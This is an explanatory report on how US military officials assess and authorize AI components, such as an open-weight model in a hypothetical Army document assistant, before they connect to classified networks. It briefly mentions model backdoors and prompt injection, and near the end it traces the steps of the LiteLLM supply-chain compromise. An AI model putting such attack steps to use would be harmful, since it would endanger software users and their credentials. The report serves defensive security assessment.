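# Security assessment of AI components before connection to military networks

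## How an AI application reaches a military network, and who examines it

An authorization to operate (ATO) is a senior official's formal decision that a computer system may run on a network at a stated level of risk. Every US military system needs one before it begins operations, whether it is a weapon, a stand-alone machine or an office application, and software that uses artificial intelligence gets no exemption. The rules come from the Department of Defense's *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022), an instruction with seven steps that run from preparing a request to monitoring the system in use. (The Trump administration prefers the name Department of War, which newer documents carry.)

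An authorization to operate (ATO) covers one system used for one purpose. In *Outpaced*, a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Carroll (2026) stresses that officials judge people, procedures and technology together, so the same program needs a separate ATO when other people use it for another mission.

The department issued the framework in 2014 and reissued it in 2022. In September 2025, the Department of War announced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct with more automation, but its policy library still listed the 2022 instruction in July 2026. The standing complaint is that approvals are slow. GovConWire's *DOW Preparing Major Overhaul of Cybersecurity Compliance Process, CISO Says* (2026) quotes the Pentagon's chief information security officer, Aaron Bishop, on a "1990s mentality", though Carroll looked for baseline figures on how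 long approvals take and found none.

### The document assistant and its parts

Suppose that a logistics office at an Army command wants a program that can search several thousand of its reports, summarize them and answer questions about them. The reports are Secret. A contractor builds the program on an unclassified network, where developers can download public software, and the office will use it on a Secret one. The office and its program are fiction, but the parts are the usual ones:

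- The base model is a large language model with 70 billion weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what a model does. Its developer has published them for anyone to download, which makes it an "open-weight" model.
- The model file holds the weights for storage and shipping. At two bytes per weight it comes to about 140 gigabytes. Some file formats can carry executable code or configuration as well.
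- The libraries are packages of other people's code, for jobs such as extracting text from a PDF.
- The containers are bundles that each hold a program together with the libraries and settings it needs, so that it runs the same way on different machines.
- The inference server is the program that loads the model and answers requests to it.
- The document store keeps the reports and finds the passages that bear on a question. The assistant then copies those passages into the model's input.
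- The user interface is the web page where staff type their questions.
- The logs record who asked what and what came back. On the Secret network the logs will themselves contain Secret text.

Without the model and its file, this is an ordinary web application. The hardware, operating system, containers and services that host the model make up the infrastructure layer, and the authorization to operate (ATO) applies to that layer. Under the 2022 instruction, a component below the level of a whole system needs only an assessment, under a procedure called "Assess Only", and no ATO. The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) puts AI models in that class. An official will therefore authorize the system around the 70-billion-parameter model, not the model itself, and the paperwork will include an assessment of the model.

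### Who does what

The system owner is the official responsible for the assistant, here someone in the logistics office. The owner describes the system, works out with the owners of the reports how sensitive the system is, chooses the safeguards, puts them in place, and keeps everything patched afterwards. A contractor may do most of the hands-on work.

The security control assessor checks the owner's work, determining whether the required safeguards exist and function, and reports to the authorizing official. Officially, the assessor is the chief information security officer of the military department or agency, who runs an assessment team and can formally delegate the role. Carroll notes that contractors can also do the assessing.

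A cyber test team probes or attacks the system to find weaknesses, including any that no checklist covers. The instruction does not list such a team among its appointed roles. Developmental and operational testers do this work under the department's separate rules for test and evaluation, but their results must go into the assessor's report and reach the authorizing official.

The authorizing official decides whether to approve the system, based on whether the remaining risk is acceptable given what the mission needs. The official may still approve it if an assessor recommends refusal or a test team breaks in quickly. The Department of Defense requires the official to be a government employee with relevant expertise in the technology. The official can delegate other duties to a designated representative but must make the authorization decision personally. The one check from above is that,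 if the risk is rated "High" or "Very High", the chief information officer of the military department or agency must record agreement or disagreement before the authorization to operate (ATO) is issued.

### From request to decision

Preparation begins when the authorizing official sets the authorization boundary, which determines what counts as part of the system. The owner lists the kinds of information inside it. The assistant will have two boundaries because an unclassified development environment needs its own ATO, as Carroll stresses. *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* (Vance, 2026) reports that an instruction on mission software that took effect in September 2026 also requires authorization for the automated pipelines that build and deliver code. The finished assistant must then get from one network to the other, possibly through a cross-domain solution, an approved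 device or system that controls transfers between networks of different classification.

Next the owner categorizes the system by how much harm would follow if its information were leaked, altered or unavailable. The authorizing official or a representative approves the categorization. Sensitivity is graded on two separate scales. Information is classified as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to the damage to national security that disclosure could be expected to cause, with "serious damage" as the test for Secret. Cloud services areCategorized by impact level (IL), which the department assigns according to the sensitivity of the data they may hold. IL2 is for public information, IL4 and IL5 are for sensitive unclassified data, and IL6 is for Secret data. If the assistant runs in the cloud on the Secret side, it needs an IL6 service. If it runs on a server in the office's own building,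 impact levels do not apply, but the classification of the reports still does.

The level required for the development environment is less clear. A system needs IL5 rather than IL4 if it counts as a "national security system", but Carroll found that people interpret the definition differently. By her account, most programs harden their development environments to IL5 as a precaution, because moving up partway through is worse than starting there. If the office's reports included raw intelligence, which usually carries the extra restrictions of Sensitive Compartmented Information, the system would need another ATO from the intelligence side.

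Once the category is fixed, the owner selects controls, which are required safeguards with identifying codes. For example, SI-7 covers the integrity of software and information. For the assistant, it could mean confirming that the model file on the Secret network matches, byte for byte, the file the assessors examined. The government's catalogue contains more than 1,000 controls, and several hundred typically apply to a military system. The owner tailors the list, writes it into a security plan along with a strategy for later monitoring, and gets the authorizing official to approve the plan. Authorizing officials differ a good deal in what they ask for. Carroll counts more than two dozen of them in the Department of the Air Force alone, with no common set of procedures.

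Few owners have to satisfy the whole list themselves, because an application can inherit controls from a platform that has its own authorization. Carroll says inheritance can cover over 80 percent of the requirement for software designed to run on such a platform. But the inherited controls concern matters like firewalls, logins, logging and patching, not how the model answers a question.

Implementing the controls means installing tools, writing procedures for staff and configuring many settings. Each Security Technical Implementation Guide (STIG) lists the secure settings for a particular type of product, such as an operating system. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the military's shared computing, oversees these guides. During this work, the owner and the contractor collect the body of evidence, which consists of the scans, test results and documents that the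 authorization decision will be based on. If the contractor's developers used a coding model to write or test the user interface, they must now also record the model and its version in this evidence, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*.

Before the assessment, the authorizing official chooses an assessor, taking into account their independence from the people who built the system, and approves an assessment plan. The assessor must then establish whether each control is in place, works as intended, and achieves its purpose. Assessments vary in thoroughness. Carroll describes methods ranging from a telephone conversation to a review of paperwork alone to a physical audit of the machines, and she thinks the result depends heavily on the individual assessor.

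The owner fixes what can be fixed and records the remaining weaknesses in a plan of action and milestones (POA&M), with steps and dates for fixing them. If the assistant's PDF library has a known flaw that its maintainers haven't patched, for example, the POA&M entry would name the flaw, give a stopgap (such as accepting only files from the office's own archive) and set a date for replacing the library.

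The package that goes to the authorizing official must contain at least the security plan, the assessment report, every POA&M, and the authorization decision document. The official can grant an ATO, grant one with conditions, allow the system to run for testing only, or refuse. An ATO can last up to three years. According to Carroll, it often lasts less, sometimes because a program has money for only one year and the official doubts that anyone will maintain its security after that.

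Monitoring is then supposed to continue for as long as the system runs. The owner should track changes, the assessor should keep testing controls, and a review should take place at least once a year. The authorizing official can downgrade or revoke the ATO at any time. But Carroll reports that continuous monitoring rarely happens and that officials tend to return to a system when its ATO is about to expire.

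### Why a learned model fits awkwardly

Much of this assumes that a competent person can examine a system and work out what it will do. That is roughly true for most of the assistant. Suppose the user interface should show a report only to people with permission to read it. The source code will contain a check for that permission. An assessor can read the check, and a tester can log in with an account that lacks permission and see what happens. If the code is wrong, a developer corrects it, and the project's history records the few changed lines with a name and a date.

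Suppose the assistant must never state a stock level that the reports do not contain. Nobody wrote a rule about this into the model. Any tendency to invent figures comes from its 70 billion weights, which were adjusted in training, and assessors cannot trace it to a single weight. The code that runs the model is readable, but it consists mostly of instructions for arithmetic on the weights, and it would run equally well with different weights that produced quite different answers. A complete review of the source code could therefore find nothing wrong and still not show whether the assistant will invent figures. Assessors can compare an operating system's settings with a STIG, but they cannot check weights this way because a weight has no correct value to look up. They can run the model and study its output, but the few hundred or few thousand questions they try will cover only a small part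 of what users could type.

Carroll illustrates this with a hypothetical case about an AI-enabled drone swarm, which she built from practitioners' experiences. An assessor who does not know AI systems asks for the standard evidence. Some of that evidence would be meaningless for the model and some is impossible to produce, so engineers and assessors spend weeks improvising translations between their vocabularies. The case makes the mismatch believable, but it cannot show how common it is.

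Changes to the application are also hard to assess. When a developer patches ordinary software, an assessor can read the patch. But if the contractor trains the assistant's model further on a few hundred new reports, billions of weights may each change slightly, and comparing the old and new files will show only that they differ. The assistant's answers can also change while the model file stays the same, because they depend on the passages that the document store supplies.

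Under the Department of Defense's instruction, a system's owner must go through the framework again after a significant modification. Carroll points out that "significant" has no precise definition, so owners of conventional software already have to guess whether an update qualifies. The assistant's owner would also have to guess whether new documents qualify, for example whether adding forty reports to the store is routine filing or a significant modification.

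## What counts as evidence, and when it must be gathered again

Assessors gather evidence about a control by examining documents and settings, interviewing staff, and testing the system. These methods come from the assessment procedures that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes alongside the government's catalogue of controls. The procedures break each control into small statements that are true or false of the system, and the assessor chooses how deeply to assess each one. To test a safeguard, the assessor makes it operate, not necessarily by attacking the system, and compares what happens with what should happen.

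SI-7, the integrity control, requires the owner to detect unauthorized changes and to decide in advance what to do about them. For the document assistant, the usual tool would be a cryptographic hash. A program calculates a short string of characters from all 140 gigabytes of the model file, and changing even one byte produces a different string. The contractor calculates the hash on the unclassified network and records it. The office calculates it again on the Secret network and compares the two.

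The assessor would examine the security plan, which should name the files that the hash check covers. A plan can easily omit the small files that accompany the weights, such as the template that arranges a user's question before the model receives it. Someone who edits that template can change the assistant's behavior without touching the weights. The assessor would also look for the recorded hash, the name of the person who approved it, and start-up logs from the inference server showing that the hashes were compared.

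In an interview, the assessor asks the administrator what she does when the hashes don't match. If she copies the file again and records the new hash, the control isn't working, even if the plan looks good. The assessor should also ask who can edit the recorded hash. If it is stored in the same folder as the model file, anyone who can replace the file can also replace the hash.

To test the integrity check, the assessor changes one byte in a copy of the model file and tries to load it on a test machine. The inference server should refuse to load the file, and an alert should reach a person. Testing is the method most likely to reveal that someone has switched the check off, for example because it slowed every restart.

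If all three go well, the assessor knows that the file on the Secret network is the one the contractor recorded, but not whether that file was trustworthy. If someone had planted a backdoor (behavior that appears only when a chosen trigger is present) before the contractor recorded the file, the hash check would still pass, because it detects only later changes.

### The Pentagon's guide for AI

The Department of Defense's tailoring guide, first issued in July 2024 and revised on July 14, 2025, is the fullest official account of what evidence to collect for an AI system. The revision mainly added controls for assessors to consider when they examine the model itself. The guide is advisory, and each part of the department may implement it as it prefers within the binding instructions. It does not apply retroactively to systems already in operation, but their owners should use it at their annual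 reviews.

In an "Assess Only" review, the team must still determine which security requirements apply to the model, tailor the controls and assess the model against them. The review mainly changes where the documentation goes, because the team adds the results to the infrastructure layer's package.

For the assistant, the model's share of the package would include:

- where the contractor obtained the model, and what is known about its training
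- a bill of materials, which is a machine-readable inventory of parts
- the results of scans and security tests
- the results of tests on how well the model performs
- a record of changes

The entry on training may lack detail, because developers who publish a model's weights often publish little about its training data. The detailed procedure for an Assess Only review is on an internal website that requires a government smart card, so outsiders can see what assessors should collect but not how the department tells them to judge it.

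Tables at the back assign controls to the infrastructure layer, the model or both for each phase of a system's life. Many of the assignments make sense. For example, physical access belongs to the infrastructure layer, provenance to the model, and penetration testing (an authorized attack on the system) to both.

Other controls are hard to apply. The development table assigns the model 33 refinements of a control on engineering principles, including "reduced complexity". An engineer can simplify a login service, but simplifying a model with 70 billion weights would produce a different model. The deployment table assigns the password rules to the model instead of the infrastructure layer, including the one about hiding characters as a user types them, although a model is a file of numbers and has no login screen. An assessor has to read "model" as the model plus some of the software around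 it, and two assessors could easily disagree about how much software to include.

Another problem is that the deployment table omits SI-7, which the development table lists for both the model and the infrastructure layer. An office that worked only from the deployment table might never check the model file after its transfer to the Secret network, when the check is most useful. The omission looks more like an oversight than a policy. The department calls the tables a starting point, and the office's ordinary list of controls would probably include SI-7 anyway.

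### What happens to a bad finding

Each round of testing includes scans of the infrastructure layer and, where there is one, the application. If a scan finds a "high" or "critical" weakness, administrators must fix it. The data scientists then retest the model, because a repair to the underlying software can disrupt it. For example, if the contractor replaces the assistant's faulty PDF library, the new version might read the columns of a stock table in a different order. The assistant would then report the wrong quantities, even though its weights had not changed and the new scan found fewer weaknesses.

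Some weaknesses will remain when the authorizing official makes the decision. The official can then refuse authorization, or proceed and justify that decision in the plan of action and milestones (POA&M), which must describe the remaining risk. If steps were skipped or the body of evidence is inadequate, a POA&M must also record those deficiencies, and the system qualifies only for an ATO with conditions.

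This works reasonably well for flaws in ordinary software, which usually have a public identifier and a severity score. No such score exists for an assistant that invents a stock level once in every four hundred answers. An assessor could call that flaw critical, or could treat it as a performance issue and leave it out of the security findings. The Department of Defense doesn't quite settle the question. It wants performance results included in the package and used to inform the risk decision, but it also states that authorizing officials "are not responsible for model performance".

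The department concedes in the guide that there is "currently no one-size-fits-all answer" to how much evidence is enough. The evidence should support an official's "reasonable acceptance" of the safeguards and the remaining risk, and developers should ask their own official what evidence is required before a model moves to the next stage.

Some flexibility is unavoidable when the same guide covers an office assistant and an autonomous vehicle, but it makes the standard of evidence depend on which official signs. It also hinders reciprocity, the practice of accepting another organization's evidence instead of repeating the work. The department encourages reciprocity for AI systems if the evidence meets the requirements of the new use. But if one official accepted fifty test questions and another wants five thousand, the second will have to start again.

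### A prototype that lacked the evidence

The Army's Next Generation Command and Control program (NGC2) is a rare public case in which an authorizing official did not have the evidence. NGC2 is meant to give commanders and soldiers one shared picture of the battlefield. In 2025, the Army awarded the defense company Anduril a $100 million contract to build a prototype with partners that included Palantir and Microsoft. Stone (2025) reports in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* that Anduril boasted of having a prototype working in a battlefield test eight weeks after the award.

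Gabriele Chiulli, the Army's chief technology officer and the authorizing official for the prototype, signed an internal memo about it on September 5, 2025. Reporters obtained the memo within a month. Chiulli wrote that the Army could not control who saw what, could not see what users were doing, and "cannot verify that the software itself is secure". Each of these three gaps in evidence corresponds to an ordinary kind of control.

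The first problem was that any authorized user could open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance or need. An assessor can find this out in minutes by logging in with a low-privilege account. The second was that the system kept no record of what users did. Without logs, nobody can show that an intruder has not already been inside, which weakens other evidence too. This helps explain why Chiulli considered "persistent undetectable access" by an adversary likely enough to treat the system as "very high risk".

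The third concerns software from other companies. The platform hosted applications that had not gone through an Army security assessment. One had 25 high-severity vulnerabilities in its code, and three more, still under review, each had over 200 vulnerabilities that needed assessment. Those three aren't necessarily less secure than the first, because nobody had finished sorting their findings, and such lists commonly include false alarms and flaws in code that the application never runs. But all three were on the platform before anyone knew how serious the findings were.

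In *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, Pomerleau quotes Chiulli's explanation: "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without oversight or process.

The companies and the Army disputed how much of this was still true. Anduril told Reuters that the memo was an "outdated snapshot" and that normal development had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir's spokesperson said that no vulnerabilities "were found in the Palantir platform". Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, first described the memo in a statement as part of a process for "triaging cybersecurity vulnerabilities" (BNN Bloomberg, *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*, 2025). He then told Stone that he thought only one application still had vulnerabilities and that many of the problems had taken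 days or weeks to fix.

The memo and all of these replies could be true. Palantir's answer covers its own platform, while the vulnerability counts concerned third-party applications. Garciga's answer is the most useful because he is a government official with access to the results, but he gave no new counts. Fixing known flaws in a few weeks is believable, but an assessor would want to see a second round of tests before accepting that the Army had also rebuilt the access rules and logging by then.

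Later accounts are better, though they still come mostly from the people running the program. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that the platform had more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors by August 2026. Joe Welch, who oversees the modernization for the Army, said every application now goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before it enters the operational environment. Other officials described continuous scanning afterwards. In a recent test, monitoring tools detected odd behavior in one application and quarantined it while investigators looked for a compromise. This is decent evidence that the Army can now monitor what its software does, which Chiulli had said it could not.

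The Army's test command evaluated an exercise with the platform in January and February 2026 and reported progress across the whole system. But the command left the review of system vulnerabilities as a focus for future events, according to *Army Modernization* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. A favorable report from a military exercise can therefore provide very little evidence about security, though in this case Army Cyber Command was conducting its own assessments alongside the tests.

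The Army's longer-term answer is a continuous ATO. The authorizing official approves a platform and its process for delivering updates. New versions can then be released without a new decision each time, as long as monitoring and active defense continue. In October 2025, Garciga expected the Palantir cloud service beneath the prototype to receive a continuous ATO shortly. By April 2026, the Army had four platforms with continuous ATOs, according to Federal News Network's *DoD Modernization Exchange 2026* (2026). In its July 2025 guide, however, the Department of Defense still planned to define criteria for granting AI systems a continuous ATO.

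### When a model changes

The memo's critics and defenders were partly arguing about whether the evidence was out of date, since it was collected in early September and the system had changed by October. Evidence about models can go out of date in the same way, and a model can change a great deal while everything around it stays the same.

The Department of Defense typically does not require a new authorization when a model is added to an approved system. The team must still put the model through the Assess Only process, scan it for vulnerabilities and determine that the risk is acceptable. The authorizing official makes the final decision, and a system whose risk has changed should get a new authorization. Before the system goes into use, its owners are also supposed to define the conditions under which they will retrain the model.

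The department doesn't list which changes make which evidence out of date. For the document assistant, a cautious owner might work from something like this:

| Change | Old evidence that no longer holds | What to gather again |
|---|---|---|
| A different base model | Nearly everything about the model, though most evidence about the servers survives | A complete Assess Only review |
| Further training on new reports | The hash and all tests of the model's answers | A new hash, a record of the training data, the full set of tests |
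| The same weights, compressed to fit a smaller server | The hash and some test results, because rounding the weights alters some answers | A new hash and a good sample of the tests |
| A patch to the inference server | Scans of that server | A new scan and a short retest of the model |
| New standing instructions to the model | Tests of the model's answers | The tests those instructions could affect |
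| More reports of the same kind in the document store | Very little | A check of their source and classification |

People are most likely to miss the rows on compression and standing instructions, because neither involves training and a developer may regard both as configuration.

The assistant's owner will know when the weights change, because somebody has to move a 140-gigabyte file between networks. An office that rents access to a vendor's model has no such warning. The vendor can release a new version under the same name and network address, and the office cannot hash a file it does not hold. Meeting SI-7 then depends on the contract. The department's tables include SR-8, a control on notification agreements, which usually covers events such as a compromise at a supplier. An office could extend these agreements to new model versions and require the vendor to keep the old version available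 until the office has tested the new one. Without such a clause, the office may learn about an update from its users.

### Replacing Claude and adding ChatGPT

In 2026, the Pentagon had to replace Anthropic's Claude on classified systems because of a contract dispute, not a change in the model. Anthropic wanted the contract to restrict the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The department insisted on being allowed all lawful uses, then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered its products off national security systems. Anthropic challenged this in court.

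Every hash would still have matched, since the weights had not changed, and the scan results were presumably the same too. But the department's judgment of the supplier had changed, so the system's owners had to assemble evidence for a substitute. Congress has created a similar trigger for other suppliers. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes a ban on the department's use of AI from DeepSeek and from countries including China and Russia, with case-by-case waivers. If the assistant's open-weight model came from such a source, the department could not use it without a waiver, even if the assessment had found no problems.

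Replacing Anthropic took the Pentagon much of the year. In March, its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start the transition (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). On September 10, Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. The work on Maven, Palantir's system for analyzing imagery and other intelligence, had moved "months ago" (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

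Scientific American reported that any replacement had to pass strict security reviews before it was connected to a classified system, and that each integration with Claude had to be removed piece by piece. Michael gave no breakdown between the reviews, the removal work and contract negotiations, so his statement does not show how long reassessment takes. He also did not say what the 90 percent was a percentage of.

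When a model is replaced, some evidence carries over. If the new model runs on the same authorized servers, their access rules, logging and patching do not need to be reassessed from scratch. Evidence about the model's answers does not carry over, because different models make different mistakes. Suppose a logistics office had learned that its old model confused two similar part numbers. Its staff would know to check for this error, and the assessor might have accepted their checking as a safeguard. The new model might not confuse those part numbers, but it might make a different mistake that nobody knows to look for. The old test questions are still worth running on the new model, because the old results are weak evidence of how it will answer.

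Michael concluded instead that the Pentagon should never again rely on one model. Using several makes sense as protection against losing a supplier, but it also multiplies the assessors' work, since each extra model must be reviewed separately and retested after every update.

GenAI.mil, the department's portal for commercial AI tools, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and officials said then that other models would soon follow. ChatGPT and Grok arrived on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). ChatGPT was approved for unclassified work "after months of security testing" (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*).

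The phrase doesn't identify the tests. The department's announcements indicate that all three products had cleared impact level 5 (IL5), the grade for sensitive unclassified data. But that grade applies to the cloud service, and a model could give very bad answers even on a service that meets it. The months of testing may well have covered the answers too, but the IL5 label doesn't prove it.

The approval will also go out of date as the product changes. The department launched ChatGPT with chat, files, projects and customized assistants, and announced that "additional features" would follow over time. A feature that lets the model search a user's files or act in another program would add risks that tests of a chat window could not have covered. The authorizing official should check which of the August results still apply each time such a feature is added.

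### What Congress has asked for

Congress has noticed that the standard is loose. The defense act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days to develop and implement a department-wide policy on the security of AI systems and models (U.S. Congress, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, 2025). The policy must address threats such as model tampering, data leaks, attacks hidden in model files, and prompt injection, which is text in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. It must also include standards for testing, auditing and monitoring, and requirements for staff training.

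The testing standards matter most here because they could replace the guide's "no one-size-fits-all answer" with a minimum that every authorizing official would have to apply. But the law does not specify how detailed the standards must be, so they could also be no more than a one-paragraph instruction to test appropriately.

The deadline was June 16, 2026, and it is unclear whether the department has issued the policy. A review of the department's existing practices, including gaps in its defenses against AI-specific threats, was due to the armed services committees by August 31.

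According to the Congressional Research Service, the same act requires mandatory timelines for authorizing officials' work on cloud-hosted applications. It also creates a team to write a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, with testing procedures and security requirements. The timelines put pressure on officials to decide sooner, but the framework may give them more to examine, so the two requirements are compatible only if assessors can use the framework quickly.

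In May 2026, a House subcommittee's text for the fiscal 2027 defense act proposed an even faster process, called the Artificial Intelligence Model Rapid Deployment Framework. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* set a goal of having AI systems running on the department's shared AI platforms within 30 days of their public release. It is unclear whether the proposal has survived into a final act.

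Thirty days is a hard target to meet, given the "months of security testing" for ChatGPT. The drafters hoped to meet it through standard vendor onboarding, reuse of earlier authorization documents, inherited controls and continuous monitoring. They kept adversarial testing and supply chain checks, and required the framework to comply with existing testing rules.

Reusing evidence would save significant time in checking the servers, but assessors would still have to test each new model's answers, and a 30-day limit would put the most pressure on that testing.

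The proposal would not have helped the logistics office directly, because it covered only centrally managed platforms that serve several parts of the department. But two of its smaller provisions would be useful anywhere. A registry would track each system's version history and security status, so an assessor could find out which version the old evidence described. The department would also have to measure how long it takes to evaluate, authorize, deploy and update AI systems, which would supply some of the baseline figures that Carroll could not find.

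## Software dependencies and the origin of components

An assessor could use a version registry to identify which version of the assistant the old evidence described, but would need a software bill of materials (SBOM) to see what that version contains. Suppose the contractor's developers chose 38 libraries by name. Each library depends on others, which have their own dependencies, so installing those 38 could easily bring in a thousand components, most of them written by people the contractor has never heard of.

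Some tools build the SBOM from the developers' files that list the packages to install, while others catalogue the contents of the finished containers. The finished containers usually give better evidence, because they also include files that developers copied in by hand and programs that came with the base image. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), guidance that the federal civilian cybersecurity agency wrote with the National Security Agency and others, calls for each SBOM to state the stage at which it was generated. It also calls for the producer, version, license, identifiers and hash of each component, and for the inclusion of indirect dependencies at every depth.

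When someone reports a new flaw in a component, an office should be able to check its software bill of materials (SBOM) and, if the component is not listed, conclude that the flaw does not affect its software. This works only if the list is complete. Compiled code is often left out, because a Python package can contain a compiled library that a tool reading only package names will miss. Where information is missing, CISA wants whoever prepares the SBOM to state whether it is unknown or withheld. An assessor can accept some unknowns, but a withheld entry is a reason to contact the vendor.

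### From raw matches to reported findings

A scanner then compares each package and version with public catalogues of vulnerabilities. An entry normally gives the affected versions and a severity score from 0 to 10, where 7 and above is "high" and 9 and above is "critical". The scanner matches packages to entries by identifier, but a catalogue may list a library under a different name from the one developers use. These mismatches can cause false alarms or missed vulnerabilities, and the misses are worse because nobody sees them.

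Suppose the scanner returns 412 matches for the document assistant. The team might work through them like this:

| Step | Matches left | Why the number falls |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scan | 412 | |
| Merge repeats | 245 | The same library sits in several containers |
| Discard false matches | 187 | The Linux supplier had fixed these flaws without changing the version number |
| Set aside medium and low scores | 50 | Monthly updates will deal with them |
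| Delete unneeded packages | 28 | Developers had left compilers and test tools in the containers |
| Upgrade | 11 | Patched versions exist and pass their tests |
| Justify unreachable flaws | 4 | The assistant never runs the faulty code |

A flaw is reachable if a user or attacker can cause the faulty code to run. If an image library mishandles an obscure file format that the application never opens, for example, that flaw is unreachable. Analysis tools search for a chain of function calls from the application's own code to the faulty function. If they find none, the team can write a justification and leave the library unchanged.

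Python makes this analysis unreliable. A program can choose a function by name while it runs, so a tool that examines the code beforehand may miss the call. Many tools also can't follow calls from Python into compiled code. Machine-learning software routinely uses both kinds of call. An assessor should therefore give a finding of "unreachable" more weight if a tester has also tried to trigger the flaw and failed. The justification should name the version it applies to, because the next update may start calling the faulty function.

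Severity scores also need some judgment, because they describe how bad a flaw could be in general, not how bad it would be on a particular server with particular users. CISA keeps a separate catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, and a "high" flaw on that list probably deserves attention before a "critical" one that nobody has exploited.

Of the four remaining matches, one is a critical flaw in the PDF library, for which no patch exists, and another is a high-severity flaw in the driver for the server's graphics processors (GPUs). The other two are in the deep-learning library that does the model's arithmetic, and the patched version changed some of the assistant's answers. Each of the four gets its own entry in the plan of action and milestones (POA&M). In a fifth entry, the office commits to clearing the 137 medium and low matches on schedule. The seven justifications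 go into the body of evidence, where the assessor can dispute them.

The same software can be described as having "412 vulnerabilities" or "four open findings", and the second sounds much better. The authorizing official should see both numbers and the reasons for the difference, because a careless team could also get from 412 to four by declaring the other 408 unreachable without checking.

### Why a patch can change the answers

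GPU drivers run on the server itself, outside the containers, so an SBOM of the containers will omit them. A flaw in a driver could still give an attacker control of the whole machine. Drivers are also hard to update alone. Each release of a deep-learning library works with certain versions of the GPU software, which in turn need a recent enough driver, so replacing one part can mean replacing all of them.

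Developers manage dependencies by pinning, which means specifying the exact version of every package. Pinning makes the software reproducible and prevents unexpected changes, but it also keeps old flaws in place until somebody updates the pinned version.

Even a correct patch can change what a model writes, because computers round numbers and the result can depend on the order in which they are added. For example, a machine that keeps only three significant digits can get two different answers when it adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds the result to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A new version of a GPU library may add the same numbers in a different order. The differences are normally tiny, but a language model picks each word by comparing scores, so a tiny difference can change its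 choice when two scores are nearly equal. Since each word depends on the ones before it, the rest of the text can then change too.

The team can measure the effect by asking the same 500 test questions before and after the patch, with random sampling turned off. Suppose 11 answers change. Ten are harmless rewordings, but one now gives a stock level as "40" instead of "40 pallets", an error that someone who knows logistics has to catch. Until the developers fix it, the office has to accept either the known security flaw or the known error in the answers, and it should record its choice in the POA&M entry.

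### Hardened images and package mirrors

The contractor can avoid much of this work by starting from an image in Iron Bank, a library of hardened container images that the whole department can use. Platform One, the Air Force's software organization, runs the library. To harden an image, somebody removes unnecessary programs, applies secure settings, scans the result and writes justifications for the findings that remain. Iron Bank's build system has no internet access, so a build can use only the outside files that contributors have declared in advance, with their hashes.

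This saves each office from inheriting the flaws of whichever public image a developer picked, and from repeating the same justifications. It does not cover the libraries that the contractor adds. Images also become outdated as researchers publish new vulnerabilities, so a copy that an office downloaded a year ago may contain known flaws despite the image's good reputation.

An internal package mirror does a similar job for libraries. Developers install from this server, which holds copies of public packages inside the organization, instead of from the internet. If staff approve each package first, a mirror keeps out look-alikes, which attackers upload under slightly misspelled names to exploit typing errors. It also protects the office if an author deletes a package the assistant needs. On the Secret network, which has no route to public sites, some kind of mirror is the only practical way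 to install packages.

A mirror that automatically fetches whatever developers request gives much weaker protection. It will copy a malicious release just as it would a good one, and may keep serving the malicious release after the public site has removed it.

### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is an open-source library that lets a program call many companies' models through one interface. Attackers compromised it twice in 2026. The October attack is more instructive because LiteLLM's official release system built the malicious version.

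Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces the attack to May, when the company accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. Staff quickly noticed, removed the file and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. On October 10 an attacker used it to enter the tool and steal a login token belonging to the owner of the company's account on GitHub, where its code is stored. The token gave the attacker control of all the code. The attacker then stole tokens from two engineers.

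On October 21 the attacker used the owner's token to switch off restrictions on the release system and pointed it at a malicious copy of the code. One stolen token started the release and another approved it. Approval normally required a special account locked to a physical device in the company's office, but the company had relaxed that rule the same week to publish fixes faster. (Wang concedes that an attacker with the owner's token could have removed the rule anyway.)

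The malicious version, 1.107.0, was available on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public source of Python packages, from about 11:40 to 13:23 UTC. The infected container images remained available until 14:20 because the company had to wake the people who could delete them. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen cloud credentials.

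A vulnerability scan would almost certainly not have caught this in time, because scanners look up known flaws and an hour-old release has no entry yet. In the March attack, the first malicious version was uploaded at 10:39 UTC, and the advisory reproduced by Openwall (2026) was published at 16:15. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts the total exposure at 2 hours 32 minutes, so the releases had already been unavailable for about three hours when the advisory appeared. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, but PyPI runs the index and should have the better records. A scan the next day would have flagged the package and helped with the cleanup, but the passwords would already have been stolen.

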